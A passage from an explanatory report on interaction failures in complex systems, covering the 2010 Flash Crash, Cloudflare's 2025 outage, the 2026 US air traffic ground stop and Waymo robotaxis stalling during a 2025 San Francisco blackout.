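SEC staff interviewed the firms that had withdrawn. The firms' systems had reached limits on losses or holdings, or prices were moving so fast that the firms suspected faulty data. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the data was right. Each firm's decision was prudent, but a single fast move in prices set off many firms' safeguards at about the same time, so their withdrawal was a correlated failure. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Berman was struck that nobody in the market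 would spend $25 million to stop the fall at 23 per cent.

### What the high-frequency traders did

The most detailed study of the futures market is Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2017). They had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts, more than 15,000 in all. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers. They used only trades from the three days before the crash to sort the accounts, so an account's behaviour during the crash did not affect how it was classed.

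On 6 May the high-frequency traders accounted for 29 per cent of trading volume, down from 34 per cent over the previous three days. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Traders who moved between markets took up most of the difference. To absorb it, the high-frequency traders would have had to hold far more contracts than they did on any of the four days.

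The high-frequency traders bought as prices began to fall. Shortly before the lowest point, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning that they accepted the prices on offer instead of waiting for a buyer to come to them. Prices fell significantly further as they sold. Yet Kirilenko and colleagues found the same second-by-second relationship between these traders' holdings and prices as on the earlier days, although the market makers' behaviour did change.

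The high-frequency programs apparently traded as they always did. On an ordinary day, a firm that sells 2,000 contracts in a hurry finds buyers, but few buyers were left that afternoon. The crash was an interaction failure because no program had to malfunction for it to happen.

Kirilenko and colleagues described the role of high-frequency traders in the crash differently in successive versions of their study. In December 2010 they wrote that high-frequency trading appeared to have made the fall worse. In a 2014 draft they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the abstract of the published version they say only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. The evidence supports the view that high-frequency traders amplified the crash, since the large sale came first and they passed on the pressure without being able to absorb it. Berman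 reached a similar view of the stock market, where 17 high-frequency firms handled between 40 and 50 per cent of the trading by value. These firms became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with everyone else.

Waddell & Reed's program followed a fixed rule. Most of the others probably did too, using rules written by people rather than learned from data, although Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers have no access to the programs' specifications. Programs can cause a crash by reacting to one another even if none of them learns or adapts, which is relevant to current research on interacting AI agents.

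### Was the large sale to blame?

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, defended the seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising again. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program made less than 5 per cent of all sales.

These figures are evidence against the idea that one seller pushed the market down alone. But volume is a misleading comparison for the sale, and was a misleading guide for the program, because much of that day's volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly. By 2:45 the program had sold 35,000 contracts, more than six times the roughly 5,500 that high-frequency traders and market makers were willing to hold. Its low share of sales in the steepest minutes may also be partly an effect of its rule, which set sales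 at 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If volume had doubled since then, the program would account for only 4.5 per cent of current sales.

The sale explains why the crash started when it did, but not why it was so deep, since prices rose after 2:45 while the program was still selling.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US government offered another explanation. It charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with **spoofing**, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao's software placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so that almost nobody could accept them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the software ran for more than four hours on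 6 May. Its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the sell orders waiting in the market.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, beyond the four months he had already spent in jail, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

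The admission does not establish that he caused the crash. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and the court found that he had manipulated prices on at least 11 other days, none of which had a comparable crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders millisecond by millisecond and found that a surplus of sell orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some program reacted to his orders, but thought it highly unlikely that the crash depended on them. His spoofing may have helped make buyers cautious earlier in the day.

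The withdrawal of buyers explains the penny prices better than either the sale or the spoofing does. But it can't explain the whole crash, because the firms Berman's colleagues interviewed pulled out of the stock market after prices had begun to move fast. The most likely sequence is that a large, hurried sale hit a market already short of buyers, fast resales disguised the shortage, and safeguards then removed many of the remaining buyers. Nervous markets do not always crash this way. Aldrich and colleagues compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, a similarly tense day with even more message traffic but no flash crash.

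Nobody seems to have predicted the crash, but parts of it were familiar. Programs that sold futures as prices fell had played a part in the stock market crash of October 1987. In 2008 the economists Huang and Wang, whose theory Kirilenko and colleagues use, had shown how a sudden excess of sell orders could crash a market without any bad news. Waddell & Reed had already made an equally large sale with better controls.

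### Why a five-second pause helped

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computer stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had installed this safeguard against a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The computer was set to pause trading if those orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent.

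Before the pause, each new sale had used up some of the few remaining orders to buy, and a buyer who took a few seconds to decide was too late to help. During the pause, no trades took place, but traders could still place, change or cancel orders, so orders could build up. The exchange then reopened with an auction that matched buyers and sellers at a single price, as it does at the start of each day. Prices steadied at once and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08.

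The five-second pause could not have reduced the seller's 9 per cent quota by much, because it lasted only a twelfth of a minute, although that is a long time for a program that trades in thousandths of a second. The new buy orders probably mattered more, because they let the market absorb the remaining 40,000 contracts while prices rose.

Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. Public reports of trades in a large share fund had fallen up to 90 seconds behind, and the recovery began just after the system started to label them as late. Perhaps traders came back because they could trust the data again. But most of the firms that spoke to the SEC used direct feeds from the exchanges and said the delays had not been much of a problem. The pause is the better explanation, but one event is not enough to be sure.

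### Circuit breakers since 2010

A halt loosens the coupling between programs by adding a delay. But on 6 May the halt covered only the futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and each firm had its own rules for stopping. Berman thought these uncoordinated pauses had made things worse.

Within months the SEC approved a trial **circuit breaker** for single shares, which paused trading on every exchange if a share's price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the trial rule with limit up–limit down price limits. For most large shares, nobody may trade at a price more than 5 per cent above or below the average of the last five minutes, and if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This prevents penny trades without halting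 trading in a share for every brief jump. The exchanges also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent.

On 24 August 2015, prices dropped sharply at the opening, and the new limits triggered almost 1,300 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. The halts disrupted the pricing of funds. A fund that holds a basket of shares normally trades close to their combined value, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They could not do this safely when some of the shares had not opened and trading in the fund kept halting, so many stayed away, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

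China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two thresholds were so close that investors had a reason to sell before the second one locked them in. On 7 January the market reopened after the first halt and fell to the second threshold almost immediately, closing for the day less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. Other worries were driving prices down that week, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the fall.

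In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the American market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days. The market reopened in an orderly way each time, but it still closed 9.5 per cent down on 12 March and 12 per cent down on 16 March. Investors had a real reason to sell, and a 15-minute halt did not change that. In the Flash Crash, many buyers were willing to return within seconds, so even a short delay could help.

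## Cloudflare in 2025 and the US air traffic network in 2026: routine changes with wide effects

Cloudflare's network and the US air traffic network each had a single operator, unlike the stock market of 2010, but both failed widely after routine work in one place. Cloudflare is an American company whose computers stand between websites and their visitors, and it runs its own network. A single contractor runs the network that links American air traffic control sites. On 18 November 2025 most of Cloudflare's traffic stopped for about three hours after its engineers changed some permissions in a database. On 13 November 2026 a technician installed a device at a remote radio site in Arkansas, and the FAA halted departures across the United States.

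### A file with too many rows

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its outage the same day. Many of its customers want to keep automated programs, or bots, off their websites, so a machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model uses a file that lists features, or individual traits of a request. Bots change quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new feature file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network.

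To build the file, a program asked a database for a table's column names. The data sat in underlying tables on many machines, and users normally reached it through a second set of tables that covered them all. The query gave the table's name but not which set it belonged to, which did no harm while the program's account could see column names only in the second set. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began letting accounts see both sets, as part of work to stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The query then returned duplicates, so a table with columns A, B and C produced a list like A, A, B, B, C, C.

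The software that handled traffic had set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the new file went over that limit. The code checked for this, but its programmers had not written code to handle a failed check, so the whole program crashed and visitors saw an error page.

The published numbers do not quite match. Cloudflare says that the model used about 60 features and that the change "more than" doubled the rows, but the list would have had to more than triple to pass 200. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, also puts the bad file at over 200 features, but neither company explains the extra rows. The underlying tables may have had columns that the others lacked, though that is a guess. The diagnosis still looks sound, because service returned once Cloudflare restored an older file.

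The Cloudflare outage was much like the loss of Ariane 5. In both cases, a limit with a large margin had never caused trouble, the value stayed below it as long as an unwritten assumption held, and the software shut down when the value exceeded it. Cloudflare's other machines could not serve as backups because they ran the same software and received the same file. The missing error handling could be called a component failure, but the outage also required the permission change, the loosely written query and the automatic distribution of the file. The machine-learning model did not contribute to the outage.

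### Why the service kept recovering

Engineers were updating the database a few machines at a time. Every five minutes the query ran on one part of the database and produced a file that went to the whole network. The file was bad if that part had the new permissions and good otherwise. With half the database updated, each new file would have had an even chance of being bad, and the chance of twelve bad files in a row, an hour's worth, would have been 1 in 4,096. The network was therefore almost certain to recover at some point without anyone repairing it, and then to fail again.

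Cloudflare's service at first kept failing and recovering. Software that breaks because of an internal error usually stays broken, so the staff suspected an attack. Criminals had recently been flooding networks with enormous amounts of traffic, and the company's status page went down at the same time as the service. That page runs on another company's equipment and shares nothing with Cloudflare's network, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both, but the page's failure was a coincidence. The service stopped recovering once the whole database had the new permissions.

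An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. Engineers spent the next hour and a half mainly on a storage service that was returning errors, which turned out to be a symptom. They did not stop the system from making new feature files until 14:24. Six minutes later they had a good file running everywhere, so they spent nearly all of the three hours finding the cause.

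The failure also made it harder for people to respond. Most customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. The company's debugging tools added information to every error, and there were so many errors that the tools used enough processing power to slow the traffic that still worked. After the repair, a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the customer dashboard again. Everything was working by 17:06.

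### An error page or a wrong score

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the traffic software to a new one, and the bad file affected the two differently. The new version crashed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Websites on the old version that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many real people, while those that did not use the scores were unaffected.

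The old version did less damage that day, so when engineers set up a bypass for two important services at 13:05, they sent the traffic to an older version. But its failures would be harder to notice in other circumstances, because it gives visitors a score of zero instead of showing an error page. A website can't tell whether a zero means that the model classified the visitor as a bot or never scored the visitor at all. A safer design would keep using the last good file, or mark the score as missing so that each customer could decide what to do without one.

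### The installation in Arkansas

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data and the radio conversations between controllers and pilots. L3Harris, a defence contractor, owns and runs it. Much of the network uses 1980s technology that gives each data stream its own fixed slot on a line, while newer equipment breaks data into packets that share the line. L3Harris has been replacing copper lines with optical fibre, and at some sites it installs a device that translates between the two methods. Juniper, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), makes the device.

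On Friday 13 November an L3Harris technician installed one of these devices at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. It began sending connection requests across the network, and so did a similar device that L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA counted 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. A modern network could easily handle that rate, but a router uses processing power on each request, and routers about 20 years old could not keep up. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CNBC that the new routers had kept working while the old ones became unreliable (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*).

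Radar and radio links began to drop in and out at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres, which control high-altitude traffic. WPXI reported that the trouble sometimes affected both primary and backup lines, so this was another common-mode failure. No centre lost all its links, but controllers could not rely on the ones they had. Aircraft already in the air landed safely.

IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* reports that the stop lasted from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern Time, which is 4 hours 21 minutes. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives its length as nearly five hours, which is closer to the time between the first faults, at about 3:30, and the end of the stop.

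### Counting the cancelled flights

Reported flight cancellations range from about 9,000 to more than 18,000, mostly because the sources counted different things. The weekend figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026), and one of the totals comes from Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*.

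| Cancelled flights | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 9,132 | Friday, flights within, into or out of the US (FlightAware, a tracking company) | IBTimes UK |
| 12,462 | Friday, including 9,082 by major airlines (FAA) | MeriTalk |
| Over 6,600 | Saturday (FlightAware) | Los Angeles Times |
| Just over 1,300 | Sunday (Cirium, an analytics company) | Los Angeles Times |
| Over 16,000 | The whole disruption, without dates | Gulf News |
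| Over 18,000 | Three days | The Straits Times |

FlightAware's total for Friday is almost the same as the FAA's figure for major airlines, so the FAA's extra 3,000 or so are probably flights by smaller operators. FlightAware's Friday and Saturday totals add up to about 15,700, close to the lower of the two overall totals. The FAA's Friday count plus both weekend days would come to more than 20,000.

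None of these figures isolates the cancellations caused by the ground stop. US airlines had been cancelling about 3.4 per cent of departures before that Friday, against 5.2 per cent on the Sunday, so about two-thirds of Sunday's cancellations would probably have happened anyway. The reported figure of 1.5 million disrupted passengers is Cirium's estimate of how many people had planned to fly on departures after 4 p.m. on Friday, not all of whom were stranded.

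### Four explanations of the flood

The companies and officials involved agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the old routers, but they describe the cause differently.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave the fullest account to a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to his testimony, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a technician first tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. He struggled again on 13 November because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. "He ultimately forced it through," Bedford said, and this caused a "firestorm" of messages that began on a backup copper line. Bedford called this a bad installation and a bad configuration. He also said it had exposed a design flaw that neither the FAA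 nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The rest of his testimony suggests that these were the damaged fibre, the forced configuration and the backup line.

L3Harris (2026) had blamed an incompatibility between two types of router the evening before. It said that the change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and that it had asked the manufacturer to change the software. The manufacturer is evidently Cisco, which made the old routers, since HPE said it had received no such request.

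HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said that the company's device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. He also told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that multicasting, a feature that sends the same message to many destinations, had been switched on and "was not necessary for this use case".

*Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes Cisco's own report, which the Journal saw. Cisco concluded that L3Harris had put devices with this broadcasting feature in the wrong places. The feature belongs at the centre of a network, and El Dorado is at the edge. Cisco also said that L3Harris took too long to detect the problem.

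All of these companies have something to lose. The FAA said that L3Harris billed it $950 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and HPE and Cisco both sell network equipment to governments. But their accounts conflict less than they seem to. A device with an unnecessary broadcasting feature, on a line with a hidden fault, could have sent its messages over the backup line to old routers that could not handle them. L3Harris can call that an incompatibility and Cisco a bad configuration, but the difference mainly affects who pays. Both Duffy and Cisco say the two kinds of router work together when set up correctly.

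The design flaw Bedford described is a more serious problem than the mistake, whoever made it. Technicians will make other mistakes, and in this network a mistake with one device at a small radio site can disturb 17 regional centres. Duffy told senators on 2 December that his department had expected the work at El Dorado to have "limited to no impact" on air traffic, which was why it went ahead on a busy Friday afternoon (KSL, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). Like the library's assumption about its aisles, this was a design assumption. It was reasonable for the radio equipment, which served one area, but wrong for the network connection, which linked the site to the rest of the network.

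These explanations are still provisional. In the same testimony, Duffy said that the misconfigured device had caused a "loop of data", meaning that messages kept circulating. He called this L3Harris's error, though he accepted that the FAA should have overseen the company better, and he placed less weight than Bedford had on the faulty fibre. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* describes his request that day for the department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris's management of the network and the FAA's oversight. Duffy accused the company of withholding its logs from 13 November, and L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since the next day. It remains unclear why the device in Amarillo, which had run for three weeks, became involved.

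### What 68 good installations could show

Officials pointed out that L3Harris had installed at least 68 of these devices without trouble. By the rule of thumb used for the hoist beams, 68 successes in a row give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4 per cent. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, and a single failure was enough to ground the country's flights. If 1 per cent of installations failed, a run of 68 successes would still happen about half the time, but the whole programme would have about 36 failures.

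The earlier installations are also weak evidence of how the device would behave at a site with damaged fibre, if the other sites had sound lines. L3Harris's first attempt at El Dorado, in October, was a better test. It failed for no known reason, and finding the reason before trying again might have revealed the fault in the line. Someone could also have tested the device in a laboratory with its main line cut or unstable. Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026) quotes a CNN source who said that investigators reproduced the failure in a laboratory after the accident and traced it to an overlooked setting.

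CNN's sources also said that the FAA had cut back its review of such work. The review used to involve at least six FAA employees, including local managers who chose a quiet time and thought through the worst cases. Now one liaison often coordinates it, and only four people in the country hold that job. The union representing FAA staff says that nobody did the older kind of review at El Dorado. The union has an interest in protecting those jobs, but the timing of the work supports its complaint.

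The FAA had also had a very similar accident in November 2009, when a technician from the company that later became L3Harris misconfigured a router in Los Angeles. The resulting outage delayed more than 800 flights, and an official report found that a system for warning engineers about overloaded routers had failed. The FAA then adopted procedures to make such changes safer. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* quotes Bedford telling the House subcommittee, "I don't think those have been effective". In 2026, Duffy and Cisco also criticised how the contractor monitored its routers.

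Nobody seems to have predicted the combination at El Dorado, but the FAA knew from experience that one wrongly configured router could disrupt flights over a wide area. In CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions*, Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, says that knowledge of how such old systems work may have been "lost to retirements or memory", an explanation Petroski would have recognised. Two months before the ground stop, a report from the inspector general's office had warned that upgrading too quickly could itself cause disruption.

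### Whether AI was involved

Days before the ground stop, the FAA had begun using an AI tool called SMART, which suggests routes and schedules to controllers, at all 22 regional centres. Many people immediately suspected it. Campbell reported in *FAA issues rare full ground stop, airplanes stuck on tarmacs nationwide* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, asked about the timing that afternoon, answered "We're looking at that". Texas Public Radio reported in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) that the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection. A company's denial is weak evidence, but officials later traced the messages to two devices, and none of their explanations involves SMART.

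A second theory linked AI to the ground stop indirectly. Several other organisations had computer trouble at about the same time, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines, Marriott and the National Security Agency. AI systems had been finding flaws in software at a record rate, and some experts and politicians thought companies were breaking their own systems by rushing to fix those flaws.

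*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A security executive told the paper that emergency fixes now go into basic systems within hours, often without full testing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that the fixes were causing short-term disruption. Jane Fraser, the head of Citigroup, said that the number of software changes had risen to five to ten times the usual level, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Financial Times article.

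An urgent fix can cause an outage, as one did at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after an outage caused by the company's feature file. To protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in a common programming library, Cloudflare's engineers changed how the network inspects requests. The change knocked out many websites for about 25 minutes (Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare fixes second outage in a month* has the company's statement).

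There is little evidence that rushed fixes for AI-discovered flaws caused the outages of November 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that there was no sign the outages were related. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found no public evidence that fixes for AI-discovered flaws had caused them. The FAA was replacing a line, not fixing a security flaw. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, and neither company linked its outage to security. Microsoft's case comes closest, but its fix was hardly rushed. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that a network change exposed a defect in a fix the company had been installing since the summer.

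A cluster of outages can also happen by chance. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 150 well-known organisations each have one newsworthy outage a year, at random times. An average week would have about three outages, but there would be a 77 per cent chance of at least one week in the year with seven or more. After an outage grounds every flight in the country, reporters also look harder for others.

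The theory may still prove right for some of the companies, since few have published an account as detailed as Cloudflare's. If hurried fixes are a growing cause of outages, most of the hurry may be unnecessary. Of the 100,000 or so flaws that researchers had made public in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. A company that could tell which flaws attackers were likely to use could test its fixes for the others properly, but it would have to decide before the attackers acted.

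### Remedies

Cloudflare's first remedy was to check the files that its own systems generate as strictly as it checks files from customers. A program that counted the features and blocked any file with more than 200 would have prevented the outage, whatever had gone wrong in the database. This remedy takes the least work, and engineers don't have to foresee how a file might go bad. But they do have to choose what to check, and a count would not have caught a file with the wrong 60 features.

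**Staged release** means sending a change to a few machines first and checking that they still work before sending it to the rest. If Cloudflare had sent each feature file to 1 per cent of its machines and waited five minutes, the bad file would have crashed part of that 1 per cent, and an automatic rule could have stopped the release. The drawback is that the bot detector's information would be five minutes older, which matters when bots change tactics quickly. Engineers would also have to monitor more than crashes, because the machines with the old software would have kept running while giving everyone a score of zero.

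Both organisations were already making their changes in stages. Cloudflare's engineers were updating the database gradually, and only 69 of the 400 new devices L3Harris had installed were in operation. Neither precaution limited the damage, because staging a change protects the rest of a system only if the first stage cannot affect it. One updated part of the database could write a file for the entire network, and one device could send messages to every regional centre. Cloudflare's gradual update also made the cause harder to find, because it produced the puzzling recoveries.

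Cloudflare also promised more **kill switches**, controls that let its staff turn off a feature everywhere at once. With the bot detector off, traffic could have flowed without scores. A kill switch is quick once staff know which feature to turn off, but Cloudflare took nearly three hours to find that out. Similarly, the air traffic network became stable after L3Harris cut off the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, but this happened hours into the trouble, once an FAA employee had helped to locate the source.

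An automatic limit can work before anyone has diagnosed the problem. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked even though no one knew why prices were falling. A similar limit could have given the old routers some protection, such as a rule to ignore any site that sent far more connection requests than a radio station normally needs. Engineers would have to set the limit carefully, because during an emergency it might cut off a working radio link.

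The FAA's main precaution was to switch off the broadcasting feature on about 60 similar devices. If Neri is right that the devices never needed it, switching it off does no harm and removes a whole group of possible interactions. The number of possible interactions grows very fast with the number of parts, as the figures for Three Mile Island showed. The Ariane 5 project could likewise have saved its rocket by turning off the alignment software at lift-off. Unneeded functions usually stay on because nobody has a reason to look at them, and people hesitate to turn off part of an old system when they are not sure what else uses it. The FAA is now searching the rest of its network for similar flaws. It has paused further installations of the new devices, and by December it still had some 1,500 copper lines to replace.

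## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The FAA's old routers failed because they received more messages than they could process. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, much the same thing happened to the remote staff who advise Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran about 1,000 cars in the city. A fire at an electricity substation knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of the cars stopped in the road to wait for advice.

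The times below come mainly from Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported the electricity company's figures. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, for an article that Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

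| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals. |
| 1:09 p.m. | The electricity company's main outage begins. |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers. Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city. |
| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for help rise far above normal. |
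| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the places he reported are clear. |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

### Why the cars stopped

American drivers are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Waymo's cars do the same, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. The assistant gives advice but does not drive. Waymo had added these checks early on as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

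They also worked for the first few hours of this outage. Waymo attributes the change at about five o'clock to the cars meeting more and more dark signals. The sun had also just set, which may have made the intersections harder to judge. One passenger told Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, that his car had coped on quieter streets, even with people crossing. It then stopped at a busy dark intersection a minute from his home. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked.

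Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area, where they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reported the stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", although only 829 were in the area. Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. If half of the stops were at dark signals, the cars still made about one such stop for every nine dark signals they crossed.

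Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is mostly right. The cars asked for help when they were unsure, as Waymo had designed them to, and the staff answered as fast as they could, so this was an interaction failure. But engineers also chose to let the cars wait in traffic lanes.

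### A queue that outgrows its staff

An invented example shows how such a backlog develops. Suppose 800 cars share a remote staff that can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each car requests help once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour. In a blackout each car requests help every 20 minutes, which makes 2,400 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 1,200 an hour.

It does not keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. Once 400 cars are waiting, the 400 still moving make 1,200 requests an hour, which is exactly what the staff can answer. The backlog levels off there, with half the fleet standing still and each request taking 20 minutes to answer. The next table repeats the calculation for other fleets with the same staff. (It ignores random bunching of requests.)

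| Cars in the blackout | Requests per hour at first | Cars waiting once the backlog levels off | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Almost none |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | Almost none |
| 400 | 1,200 | 0, with no capacity to spare | Almost none |
| 800 | 2,400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 1 hour |

An engineer who tests one car at a dark intersection will see it send a request for help, get an answer and drive on. A test with 100 cars would go just as well, much as the Millennium Bridge would have passed a test with 150 people. A small blackout would not reveal the problem either, because the staff can keep up until about 320 of the 800 cars are in the dark area, if the rest send requests at the normal rate. The checks therefore worked only up to a limit that depended on the size of the fleet, and testing a single car could not reveal that limit.

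A company could look for this limit without putting cars on the road by sending its staff simulated requests at several times the usual rate. It would still have to guess how often cars would request help in a real blackout.

Outsiders cannot put real numbers into the example because Waymo has not published how often its cars request remote help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time that February for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. If 70 were also on duty on 20 December and had handled only cars in the blackout area, each would have had about 12.

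Sharing staff in this way saves a lot of money. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) calculated how many people a remote centre needs when requests arrive in batches, and found such centres much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. In their main example, a batch comes from a single car, when software turns its request into several possible situations for different people to judge. In a blackout, many cars can request help at once, so the size of the batch grows with the fleet.

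*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) described a scenario closer to what happened in San Francisco. It used an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every car were automated. It calculated that a large emergency lockdown would produce 147,000 requests if every vehicle caught in it needed a remote driver at once, far more than those operators could handle.

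### What else may have held the cars up

Early reports suggested that the mobile phone network, which the power cut had disrupted, might be to blame. A complete loss of signal cannot be the main explanation, because a surge of requests reached Waymo's staff. Poor coverage in some streets could still have delayed the replies.

Pictures from that evening also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, as Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If one car is stuck behind another, answering its request achieves nothing until someone has dealt with the car in front, so staff who take requests in order of arrival may spend their time on cars that cannot move. Smith thought such jams might be hard to clear under an approach that treats each car "as independent rather than as part of a broader system".

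He labelled this as speculation, but later evidence supports it. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, Fast Company found in city records that six Waymos had blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven had blocked a road at Alamo Square. Waymo also told the city afterwards that it had created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

When a driverless car cannot continue safely, its standard response is to stop. Engineers call the resulting state a **minimal risk condition**. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this idea assumes other traffic can adapt to a stationary car, which is reasonable for one car with a broken sensor but less so for several at the same intersection. The paper lists a 2023 case in which around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach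 and could not clear the road. Smith had argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop.

### What the city, the state and a senator found

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA's account of it says Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo knew of two cars that police or firefighters had moved, while the head of the city's emergency department, Mary Ellen Carroll, said city responders had moved many.

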